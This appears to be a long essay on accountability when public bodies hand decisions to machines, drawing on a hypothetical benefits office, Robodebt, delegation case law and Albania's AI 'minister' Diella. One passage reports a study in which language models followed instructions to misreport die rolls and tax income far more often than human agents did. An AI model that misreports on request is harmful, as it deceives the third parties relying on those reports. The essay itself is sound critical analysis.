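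The forum for the benefits office is the tribunal, which gets the information it needs from records. The office has to keep the evidence the system read, the evidence setting in force on the day of the decision and the software version. A system can produce such a log without being able to suffer. The log may even be fuller than a caseworker's note, because a caseworker who fears a reprimand has a reason to leave things out.

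Questioning is harder. The tribunal can rerun the claim without one of the doctor's letters to see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a caseworker. But to learn why the office treats a missing specialist's report as decisive, it has to ask whoever approved that setting. So the office needs an official who understands the system well enough to defend it, or to admit that she can't. Judgment depends on the tribunal's own competence and independence rather than on whether a person or a machine made the decision.

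The tribunal can reverse a refusal, order the office to pay the arrears and make it change a setting in the system without penalizing anyone. Only a penalty requires someone with something to lose, and that person need not be the one who made the decision. A caseworker usually loses nothing when the tribunal overturns her refusal. It matters more that someone with power over the system has reason to fear the outcome of a hearing.

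Some mistakes never reach the forum. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) notes that an employer who lets software reject job applicants gets no feedback about the people it turned away. The benefits office would likewise hear of wrongful refusals mainly from those who appeal. When a decision has serious consequences, Abiri recommends a short letter explaining the reasons in plain language, along with a predictable way to get a second look. A letter that named the missing evidence would help a sick claimant decide whether an appeal was worth the effort.

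### Harms that nobody deserves blame for

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible because she can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so its makers cannot predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to step in. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame, and that society must either give up these machines or accept that the usual way of assigning responsibility no longer covers them.

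Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less responsible they are for its choices. The commanding officer did not choose the target either. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

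This seems to excuse the officer too easily. If he sent out a weapon knowing that it might attack people who had surrendered, he risked their lives. People blame a driver who shuts her eyes on a busy road, even though she can't predict whom she will hit. Suppose the benefits system's trial shows that it wrongly refuses about 20 of every 1,000 valid claims. The director can't tell which claims those will be, but she can fairly answer for accepting that error rate and for what the office does to find the people affected. The responsibility gap then covers only harms that the deploying body had no reason to expect and took proper care to avoid.

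Danaher argued in 2016 that filling this gap would still leave another, which he called the retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people want to punish a wrongdoer, and he cited psychological research suggesting that they care more about what the offender deserves than about deterring anyone. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers may not have done anything bad enough to deserve it. Danaher feared that the public would then turn on scapegoats, who could include reviewers with little real control over the machine, or would lose faith in the law. He also saw an opportunity for people who want to abandon retribution.

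The retribution gap is a prediction about how people will feel, and the feeling is not always justified. If an office took every reasonable precaution and a harm happened anyway, the lack of a culprit is a good reason not to punish anyone. A claimant may find that maddening, but it doesn't wrong her. She has a much stronger complaint if someone was to blame and the machine made that person hard to identify.

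### What liability can and cannot do

The obvious reply to Matthias is that the law often makes people pay for harms they could not foresee. Employers pay for their employees' negligence, and in many countries the maker of a defective product pays without proof that it was careless. A legislature could similarly require the benefits office to compensate everyone the system wrongly refused, whatever the cause. Claimants would not have to identify the engineer at fault, and the office would have a reason to reduce its mistakes.

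How strong a reason depends on how many people claim. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1,000 people $5,000 each, which saves the office $5 million. If only 200 of them appeal, and each receives the $5,000 plus another $1,000 for the trouble, the office pays out $1.2 million and is still $3.8 million better off. In general, if each wrongful refusal saves an amount s and a share q of the victims succeed in claiming, the office stops profiting only when it pays each of them at least

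s/q

which here is 5,000/0.2, or $25,000. Few compensation schemes pay five times the loss. The alternative is to raise q, for instance by checking a random sample of refusals whether or not anyone has complained.

Even generous liability would provide only part of accountability. A public body pays with public money, some of it from the people it harmed, and the official who approved the system may lose nothing. The parties can also settle without anyone explaining what happened. In Bovens's terms, the office has then faced a consequence, but the forum has learned little and may have judged nobody. That may satisfy claimants who mainly want their rent covered, but it will not satisfy those who want to know who decided to treat them this way.

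### Whether punishing the machine would help

Some purposes of punishment don't require whoever is punished to feel anything. Switching off the benefits system stops it from refusing claims, just as prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses while he is inside, and retraining the system is like reforming an offender. But an engineer would switch off or retrain any faulty program, so calling this punishment adds nothing.

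Punishment deters people because they hear what happened to someone else and do not want it to happen to them. Punishing one copy of a program to deter the others is unnecessary, because an engineer can change them directly. Retribution against a machine fails for the reason Sparrow gave, unless machines can suffer and deserve to.

Expressing condemnation is the hardest purpose of punishment to rule out for machines. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan has argued that victims might get satisfaction from taking revenge on a robot that hurt them. Perhaps refused claimants would enjoy watching the office delete the system. But their satisfaction would depend on seeing the system as the wrongdoer, and the people who chose the system would be the most pleased to see it blamed.

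English law once had a practice close to punishing machines. Until 1846, the Crown could claim an object that had caused a death, or its value. Parliament abolished the practice after inquest juries began to penalise railway companies by putting high values on their locomotives, sums the companies then had to pay. The same year, Parliament let the families of people killed through someone's fault sue those responsible directly, including railway companies.

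### Institutions in which nobody answers

Government offices made responsibility disappear long before they had computers. In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, an intricate system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible. She argued that if tyranny means government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left who could even be asked to answer for what is done.

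Arendt still thought bureaucrats could be blamed. Writing about the trials of Nazi officials, she pointed out that a court does not accept a defendant's plea that he was a mere cog, because it tries a person and can ask why he became a cog and remained one. The question makes sense because the official could have refused. If the benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a machine, nobody can ask the machine that question. People can still ask the director, but she is one person, and the office used to have dozens of caseworkers who might have balked at a bad instruction.

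Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. Courts still fine companies, even though the cost may fall on shareholders or customers who knew nothing about the wrongdoing. The law allows this unfairness because a company has assets and can change how it behaves. If that justifies fining a firm that sells unsafe brakes, it is hard to see why a firm that sells an unsafe benefits system should be exempt.

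American judges are a harder case for anyone who thinks people who make decisions must bear the consequences of their mistakes. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), a judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who believed the surgeons were removing her appendix. She learned the truth after marrying and failing to conceive, and she sued. The Supreme Court held that the judge was immune because he had been acting as a judge.

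The law deliberately shields judges from lawsuits over their rulings so that they can decide against powerful people without fear. It relies instead on hearings, published reasons and appeals to prevent or correct mistakes. *Stump* is shocking partly because none of these protected the girl, who could not appeal the decision because she did not know about it. The case suggests that a decision-maker who bears none of the consequences is tolerable only when the other parts of accountability work, and this applies to the director's system as much as to judges.

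### Hiding behind a system

People sometimes use a process to conceal their own responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. They hold that a responsible person owes others an account of her reasons and intentions, and that laundering prevents people from demanding it.

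Their simplest example involves only people. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but would rather avoid a fight. He hands the decision to a committee he has filled with people who share his view. When the subject's supporters complain, he tells them the committee decided.

Rubel and colleagues set out five conditions. Someone is morally responsible for an area. She gives another person, body or process a causal role in what happens there. She presents this process as having a reassuring quality, such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures how much she caused, and as a result she fails to properly account for things she is responsible for.

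The final condition keeps ordinary delegation from counting as laundering. Suppose the head of department also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but only because nearly everyone in the department dislikes it. He sets up the committee because he believes the department should decide such things together. He owes his colleagues an account of why he formed the committee, and he can give an honest one.

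A similar contrast could arise at the benefits office. One director wants to cut spending, so she picks the strict evidence setting because it refuses more people, and tells claimants that an objective system assessed their evidence. Another picks the same setting, publishes it, and defends it to the tribunal. The software refuses the same claims in both cases, but only the first director launders her agency, because she uses the system to hide her own choice.

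Laundering doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system sold advertising aimed at people in openly antisemitic categories and suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles, and an executive said the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues don't doubt this, but they still consider it a clear case of laundering. Facebook had to account for its choice to sell advertising while employing as few people as possible to oversee it.

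### How Robodebt made people debtors

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of automated government going wrong. The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, used it to look for people who had been overpaid because they had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's annual earnings from tax records, averaged them over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that she had reported correctly. If she did not, it demanded the money back. Some demands concerned benefits from as far back as 2010.

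Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. The program divides $13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by, say, 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the program calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $2,600, when she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular.

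Officials had used averaging before, but rarely. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the average was realistic. The new scheme no longer required officials to have that evidence and left recipients to find it, which could mean getting payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

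*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost $752 million in repayments. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* cites the later Royal Commission's higher figure of 526,000 people and reports that the scheme cost the government $565.2 million, although the government had hoped it would raise $1.7 billion. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

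### Who knew

Staff in the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme in 2014, under pressure to find savings. They believed that a section of the Social Security Act let them average people's income, but it allowed this only in particular circumstances. That year a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also compared averaged debts with the amounts staff had worked out by hand, and found that just over 95% differed.

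Social Services objected again in January 2015. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, Human Services appears to have dealt with the objection by removing references to averaging from its brief to the minister, Scott Morrison. The brief still noted that the law would need changing, but did not make it obvious why. Morrison approved further work on the plan in February. The version that a Cabinet committee approved in March left out averaging and included an assurance to ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

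By the end of 2016, journalists and welfare groups were publicly attacking the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Human Services also paid the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to review the scheme, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

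Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefits cases, ruled that averaging a person's income could not by itself establish a debt. The department kept averaging other people's incomes and did not appeal, so the question never reached a higher court. The tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so others in the same position were unlikely to hear of them. The scheme ended in late 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful.

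The tribunal's failure is perhaps the most worrying part of the story for the director's plan. Her claimants can also appeal, but correcting one refusal doesn't help the next claimant unless somebody has a duty to change the setting that caused it.

### What followed for the officials

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging. ABC News reported that the government agreed to return the money and pay compensation but did not admit liability. In 2025 it agreed to pay the victims a further $475 million.

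The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. One was that the government should publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* quotes her view that elements of misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of abusing official power, "appear to exist".

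The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalize those who had already left, a weakness Holmes had asked Parliament to fix.

She had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action on them. After many complaints, the commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest concerning one of the six. An independent former judge reopened the matter, and an investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner who had not made the original decision.

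Its report, published in March 2026, found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. The investigators did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because courts could not use key admissions by the two and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove a crime.

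Those admissions show how the parts of accountability can conflict. An inquiry that can force people to talk finds out more, but in return the law often stops prosecutors from using what they said. Australians learned in unusual detail what their officials had done, and many will feel that too little happened as a result. Danaher describes a retribution gap that opens when there is no guilty person to punish, but here one opened even though an official body had named two people.

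### Whose stake was missing

The software bore none of the consequences, but a stake in the outcome would not have changed its results, because it only divided by 26 and subtracted. A caseworker told to do the same calculation would have produced the same debts, even if she had been on benefits herself the year before.

There was also no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The program did not learn, and Human Services had measured its errors before the scheme began.

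The officials had the wrong kind of stake in the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department describes intense pressure to deliver savings and to "just get it done". Pleasing ministers is good for a career, so an official's interest in the scheme was similar to the mayor's interest in *Tumey*. The government also stood to keep whatever it recovered.

Even if the officials had been exposed to the rule themselves, fear of losing money would hardly have restrained them. If an official had a 1 in 50 chance of one day receiving a false debt of $2,600, her expected loss was $52, far less than a promotion is worth. But an official who thought of herself as a possible claimant might have asked more questions. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal scholar's blog post, quotes Holmes on the "different mindsets" people can bring to welfare, one of which is to recognise that many citizens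 will need income support at some time in their lives.

Better knowledge might have done more. Holmes recommended that senior staff spend time serving the public at the front line, and that the agency set up proper ways for front-line staff to be heard. But the people who mattered most already knew enough, since they had the legal advice and the 95% figure. The scheme survived because neither Cabinet nor the Ombudsman got an honest account of this information. Officials who expect to be punished have more reason to hide such things, so raising the penalties without securing the records could make matters worse.

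Critics of automation are right, though, that it removes human judgment from individual cases. Human Services planned 866,857 checks, far more than its staff could have done by hand, and the program ran the same calculation each time. Some caseworkers would have noticed that the woman with the $2,600 debt had been unemployed, and a few might have refused to send the letter.

### What people ask machines to do for them

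*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine makes it easier to do wrong. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The first study had 597 participants and the second, which let people choose whether to delegate, had 801. The results were nearly the same in both.

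| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when their instructions were less explicit. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport a roll without having to write down a lie such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". The researchers expected this pattern, but were surprised that even people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves.

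In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some for another person and some for a language model. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and with the die rolls there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a second task, declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more. Those writing to a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for those writing to a person.

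Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the four language models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Adding a warning usually made the models less likely to obey. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting that named the task and came at the end of the user's own instructions, and a general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect. Developers have since replaced all four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The sums were also tiny, and no participant risked being called before a tribunal.

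The refusals are hard to reconcile with the idea that deciders behave well because they have something at stake. The human agents earned more by obeying, which gave them a reason to cheat, but when told to cheat fully, most did not. Arendt thought that people who reflect on what they are doing hold a kind of conversation with themselves, through which, according to *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, they learn what not to do. Something like that seems to have restrained these agents, and paying a machine a share of the winnings would not have produced it.

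Köbis and colleagues advise against instructing machines in ways that let people claim they did not know how the machine would carry out their wishes. "Reduce spending by 10%" is one such instruction. If the director gave it to the firm, the firm could meet it by requiring a specialist's report that many sick people cannot get, and neither of them would have written that the office should turn those people away. She would find it harder to sign a page stating which evidence the system requires, how many valid claims it is likely to refuse as a result, and why she thinks that is acceptable. If she did sign it, the tribunal could ask her about it.

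## How far authority to decide can be handed on

The tribunal could use a signature on that page to identify whom to question, but the signature would not show that the director had any right to give the decisions to a machine. Nobody elected her or the caseworkers, yet most people accept that a caseworker may refuse a claim. The usual explanation is delegation, in which someone passes on the power to decide but keeps the authority it came from.

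### From the voters to the caseworker

In a parliamentary country, voters choose a legislature, which passes the statute on the allowance and puts a minister in charge of the office. The minister appoints the director, who assigns claims to caseworkers. Everyone who hands on power keeps some ability to instruct the next person, review the results and take the power back.

| Who hands on the power | How they instruct | How they review | How they revoke |
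|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, to the legislature | By choosing between programmes | By following its record | By voting members out |
| Legislature, to the minister | By statute | Through questions and committee hearings | By changing the statute or bringing down the government |
| Minister, to the director | Through general policy | Through reports and statistics | By replacing her |
| Director, to a caseworker | Through guidance and training | By reading her files | By moving her to other work |
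| Director, to the system (proposed) | Through its settings | When a claimant complains | By switching it off |

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the chain also has to run through the right level of government. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI in those services. A system authorised in London could therefore affect patients whose care is the responsibility of the Scottish or Welsh government.

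On this account, a caseworker may refuse claims because people with authority gave her the task and can still correct her, whether or not she risks falling ill herself. This is a problem for the objection that a legitimate decider must bear the consequences, because delegation seems to explain her authority without any such stake. The objector can reply that only someone with a stake is fit to receive delegated power. But the foreign arbitrator has no stake either, so the objector would have to explain why a machine is disqualified and the arbitrator is not. A more promising argument is that a machine cannot be part of the chain of delegation for some reason other than its lack of a stake.

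### What courts let officials pass on

Lawyers start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. A legislature that gives a task to one body has presumably chosen that body for a reason, and the choice would count for little if the body could pass the task to anyone it liked. In *Barnard v. National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board with the power to discipline London dockers had left suspensions to its port manager. The English Court of Appeal held that his suspensions had no legal effect.

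The maxim is only a presumption, and a statute can override it expressly or by implication. The courts have gone further for British ministers. During the Second World War a ministry requisitioned a food factory, and the company complained that an official had signed the order without the minister considering it. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), Lord Greene answered that no minister could personally take every decision the law assigns to him. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister must answer to Parliament for it, and for giving the job to someone too junior if he did so.

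The *Carltona* principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, and the court held that the law had required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

Lord Greene's practical point applies just as well to a director with too few caseworkers. But he was describing officials who worked under the minister, and software is not an official. This difference mattered in an Australian case, *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, with a lump sum. He paid, and the office then asked for more interest. Two of the three judges sided with the office, holding that it had made no decision to waive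 the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Critics of automation usually want a human mind behind each decision to protect citizens, but here that requirement allowed the government to seek interest that its letter had appeared to waive.

A legislature can remove the legal doubt. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefits decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. The director's statute refers only to staff, so she should ask for a similar amendment before she relies on *Carltona*.

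American courts have worried more about private recipients of public power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The court objected that private businesses might have interests opposed to those of the competitors they were regulating. Congress then passed a law that let producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The court upheld that law in 1940.

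The US Supreme Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private non-profit company calculates the figures that determine how much phone companies must pay into the fund. Those figures take effect unless the Federal Communications Commission acts within 14 days. The challengers called the commission a rubber stamp, but the court ruled six to three that the commission's power to revise the figures was enough.

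In the benefits office, the firm similarly proposed the evidence setting and officials approved it. On the American model, that would be acceptable as long as the officials could have rejected the proposal. The law of delegation is therefore less restrictive of the director's plan than the maxim suggests, though she would still need to get permission and keep the final decision.

### People choose the goals and the machine applies them

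*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is the best-known legal defence of delegating decisions to machines. People have to write the precise mathematical objective that a machine-learning system needs. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency therefore still chooses the goals and hands on only the work of reaching them, somewhat as it does when it relies on a measuring instrument. They think this should satisfy American courts, which allow Congress to delegate if it gives the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow. They also see less danger than in *Carter Coal*, because an algorithm has no business interests of its own to favour.

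A defender could add that software may carry out the voters' wishes better than people do. A caseworker who thinks the statute too generous can quietly apply a stricter test, and nobody may notice for years. A machine that reliably applied the legislature's test would leave less room for this.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson answer that the same reasoning would let machines write the rules too. The legislature could set the goal of relieving hardship among the sick within a fixed budget and let software define who counts as sick. People would still have chosen the goal, with the machine only working out how to reach it.

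The defence has no natural stopping point, but neither does delegation to people. Congress often gives an agency a broad aim and lets it write detailed rules, yet nobody concludes that Congress could simply tell the agency to govern well. Courts have found it hard to say where the limit lies. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down federal laws for giving the executive too little guidance, both times in 1935. So a defender can accept a machine that applies rules without accepting one that writes them, but has to say how specific the goals must be.

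A goal that looks complete can still leave a policy choice open. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims one setting produces 30 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful payments, while a more lenient one produces 12 and 40. An engineer told to minimise mistakes will choose the first, because it makes 40 mistakes rather than 52. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the lenient setting is better, with a weighted total of 76 against 100. "Minimise mistakes" treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, and the office may have adopted that view without anyone discussing it.

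German law is meant to keep such choices with people. Since 2017 the general statute on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. A machine would probably be allowed to check for the documents that prove an illness if the director's statute listed them, but probably not to decide whether a doctor's letter is convincing.

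Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, doubt that the most advanced systems are still accurately treated as tools. They propose regarding some of them as actors in society alongside people, states and firms, in the sense that they shape events on a large scale. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or have rights. They note that existing American limits on delegation assume that humans make the decisions.

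If the benefits system is a tool, the director isn't delegating when she uses it, and she still makes the decisions. If it is more like an official, she needs permission to appoint it. The tool description fits a program that checks claims against a published list better than one that has learned from old files which claims to refuse.

### Whether some decisions must stay with a person

Zeynep Engin and the statistician David Hand proposed in 2025 that some public decisions form a "non-delegable core", which governments must not hand to machines however well the machines perform. Engin and colleagues develop the argument by treating authorisation as a relationship between human beings. They argue that nobody receives the authority if a chain of authority ends in a machine, so it has to end in a person who can bear responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule.

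A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or a moral judgment that nobody could fully specify in advance. Engin and colleagues count individual welfare decisions among their examples, so the core may well include refusals of the allowance. They think a person has to take part in making these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or check them afterwards. They don't claim that machines decide badly, unlike the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom.

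They reply to three objections. The first is that decisions made under rules written by people are already human decisions. They answer that core decisions are the ones no rule could settle beforehand, so writing the rules doesn't amount to making the decision. The second is that another AI could check the one making the decisions, but they point out that this makes the chain longer without bringing it to a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but reply that it improves the outputs without providing anyone to answer for them.

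The claim that a chain of authority must end in a responsible human being is convincing, but the director can be that person. If she authorises the system, publishes its settings and defends them before the tribunal, the chain for each refusal ends with her. A person can be responsible for a decision without being present when it is made, as the minister in *Carltona* was for thousands of decisions he never saw. A defender of the core will say it matters that officials took those decisions, but must then explain why one answerable human being is not enough.

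The reply about rules gives a reason for someone to decide some claims individually. If a claimant cannot get a specialist's report because the only clinic in her region has closed, nobody chose to refuse people in her position. The director cannot truthfully say that she decided the claim when she approved the setting, so someone should decide it now. The reason is much weaker for a claimant who says in her application that she has recovered and gone back to work.

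For this reason the list of core decisions seems too broad. A fine for filing a tax return late is an exercise of coercive power, but it is hard to see what taxpayers gain if an official takes part in each one. The argument depends mainly on the need for moral judgment, while rights and irreversible harm show how much is at risk without it. On this narrower reading, people must take the decisions that the rules leave open and authorise the machine that takes the rest.

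Somebody still has to notice which claims the rules leave open. If the system does the sorting, it has the power to keep a difficult case from reaching a person. The director's plan relies on claimants to object, which is hardest for those who are too ill to write.

Engin and colleagues recognise that putting a person into every decision has its own problem. The better a system performs, the harder it is to second-guess and the stronger the pressure to defer to it. A caseworker who had to approve 200 of the system's refusals in an eight-hour day would have under two and a half minutes for each, and might approve them all without making any of the decisions herself.

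She would also miss patterns that appear only in the totals, such as a slightly higher refusal rate for people whose illness comes and goes. Engin and colleagues say that when harm builds up across many decisions, governments need an institution that continuously monitors the decisions and has the power to correct the pattern. They apply this mainly to online content moderation, but a benefits office would need it too.

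### Whether the director had the right in the first place

People can hand on only the power they hold, so Stone and Mittelstadt insist that the question of whether a body has the right to decide comes before the question of how fairly it decides. They agree with the computer scientists Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan that someone who starts by discussing how to make a system fair has tacitly accepted that its owner should have the power.

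Not every new program needs a new vote. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power that was already legitimate stays legitimate if nothing important changes, as when a company screens job applicants under existing employment law. Power needs a new justification when automation creates a new relationship, either by giving a new party power over people or by changing the power an existing party has.

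The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI raises no new demand of this kind, because governments use it inside systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that the amount of coercion is not the issue. A claimant could face as much state power as before and still be subject to someone new.

Both changes occur at the benefits office. The firm is a new party, since its engineers influence who gets the allowance and no legislature gave them that role. The director's power changes too, because she can now make decisions stricter without first persuading her staff. Her old authority over the staff does not obviously cover this new power.

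Having officials approve the firm's setting is a sensible fix, but only if they understand what they are approving. Engin and colleagues warn that a public body has lost control before a system starts running if it cannot specify what it needs, test the supplier's claims or challenge the supplier when the system fails.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. He argued for the machine on the grounds that it had no stake. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as telling the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals. He called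 Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult.

The law gave Diella much less authority than the announcement did. The president's decree of 12 September appointing Rama, which AI World quotes, also made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence". Diella was not among the ministers the president appointed three days later, as Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* noted. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the law firm Akin, explains that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and that observers therefore saw the appointment as symbolic. On paper, then, the power is Rama's, though the decree does not mention contracts.

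The government's website still calls Diella a minister of state. The Albanian Council of Ministers reports that Diella had handled 972,000 interactions on the public services portal by September 2025, and that 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. Sealing a document a citizen has requested involves far less discretion than choosing who will build a road. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and reported that the government had disclosed nothing about its training data, code or human supervision.

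Parliament had little chance to find out more. When the new government presented its programme on 18 September, Rama had a video played to the chamber in which the avatar Diella said that it might not be human but was constitutional. Members could not question a recording as they could a minister speaking in parliament. Opposition members walked out.

It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for what it does. Rama is responsible for how Diella functions, but a losing bidder still would not know who would answer if Diella picked the wrong company.

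The people around Diella have caused more trouble than the machine itself. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that when Diella completed its first year in September 2026, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that developed it over alleged bid-rigging. They suspect managers there of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have seized assets worth more than €40 million. No court has convicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But Rama offered Diella as a way to avoid favouritism towards friends and cousins, and the people who supply its data and check its results may still have friends and cousins to favour.

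The actress Anila Bisha has sued the government for €1 million over the use of her face and voice. She says she agreed to be the virtual assistant on the portal but never to be a minister. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella but let Bisha's case go ahead. Her complaint, that the government received permission for one purpose and used it for another, has the same form as the maxim about delegation.

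On 25 September 2026, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania was the first country to introduce such an AI "instrument", as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. "Instrument" fits Diella's legal position better than "minister" does. Unless Diella has begun to award contracts, it has been a test of what governments will say about machine rule but hardly of machine rule itself.

### Whether anyone can stop it, and whether they do

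A chain of delegation is meaningful only if the people in it can control what happens further down. Two tests of any proposal are whether somebody in the chain can understand, block and reverse a decision, and whether anyone ever does.

Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Engin and colleagues recall that international banking rules required large banks to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators lacked the technical skill to judge whether the models worked, and many found out only in the 2008 financial crisis. The director would have the same problem if she received the system's full code but employed nobody who could read it.

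The power to stop a system depends on having an alternative to it. If the director dismisses her caseworkers once the system is running, she keeps the legal right to switch it off but loses any practical way to do so, because the claims would pile up unread. Engin and colleagues extend this worry to later voters, who may inherit a system they never chose and cannot easily remove. Reversal also has limits, since the office can pay a claimant her arrears after six months but can't give her back the flat she lost in the meantime.

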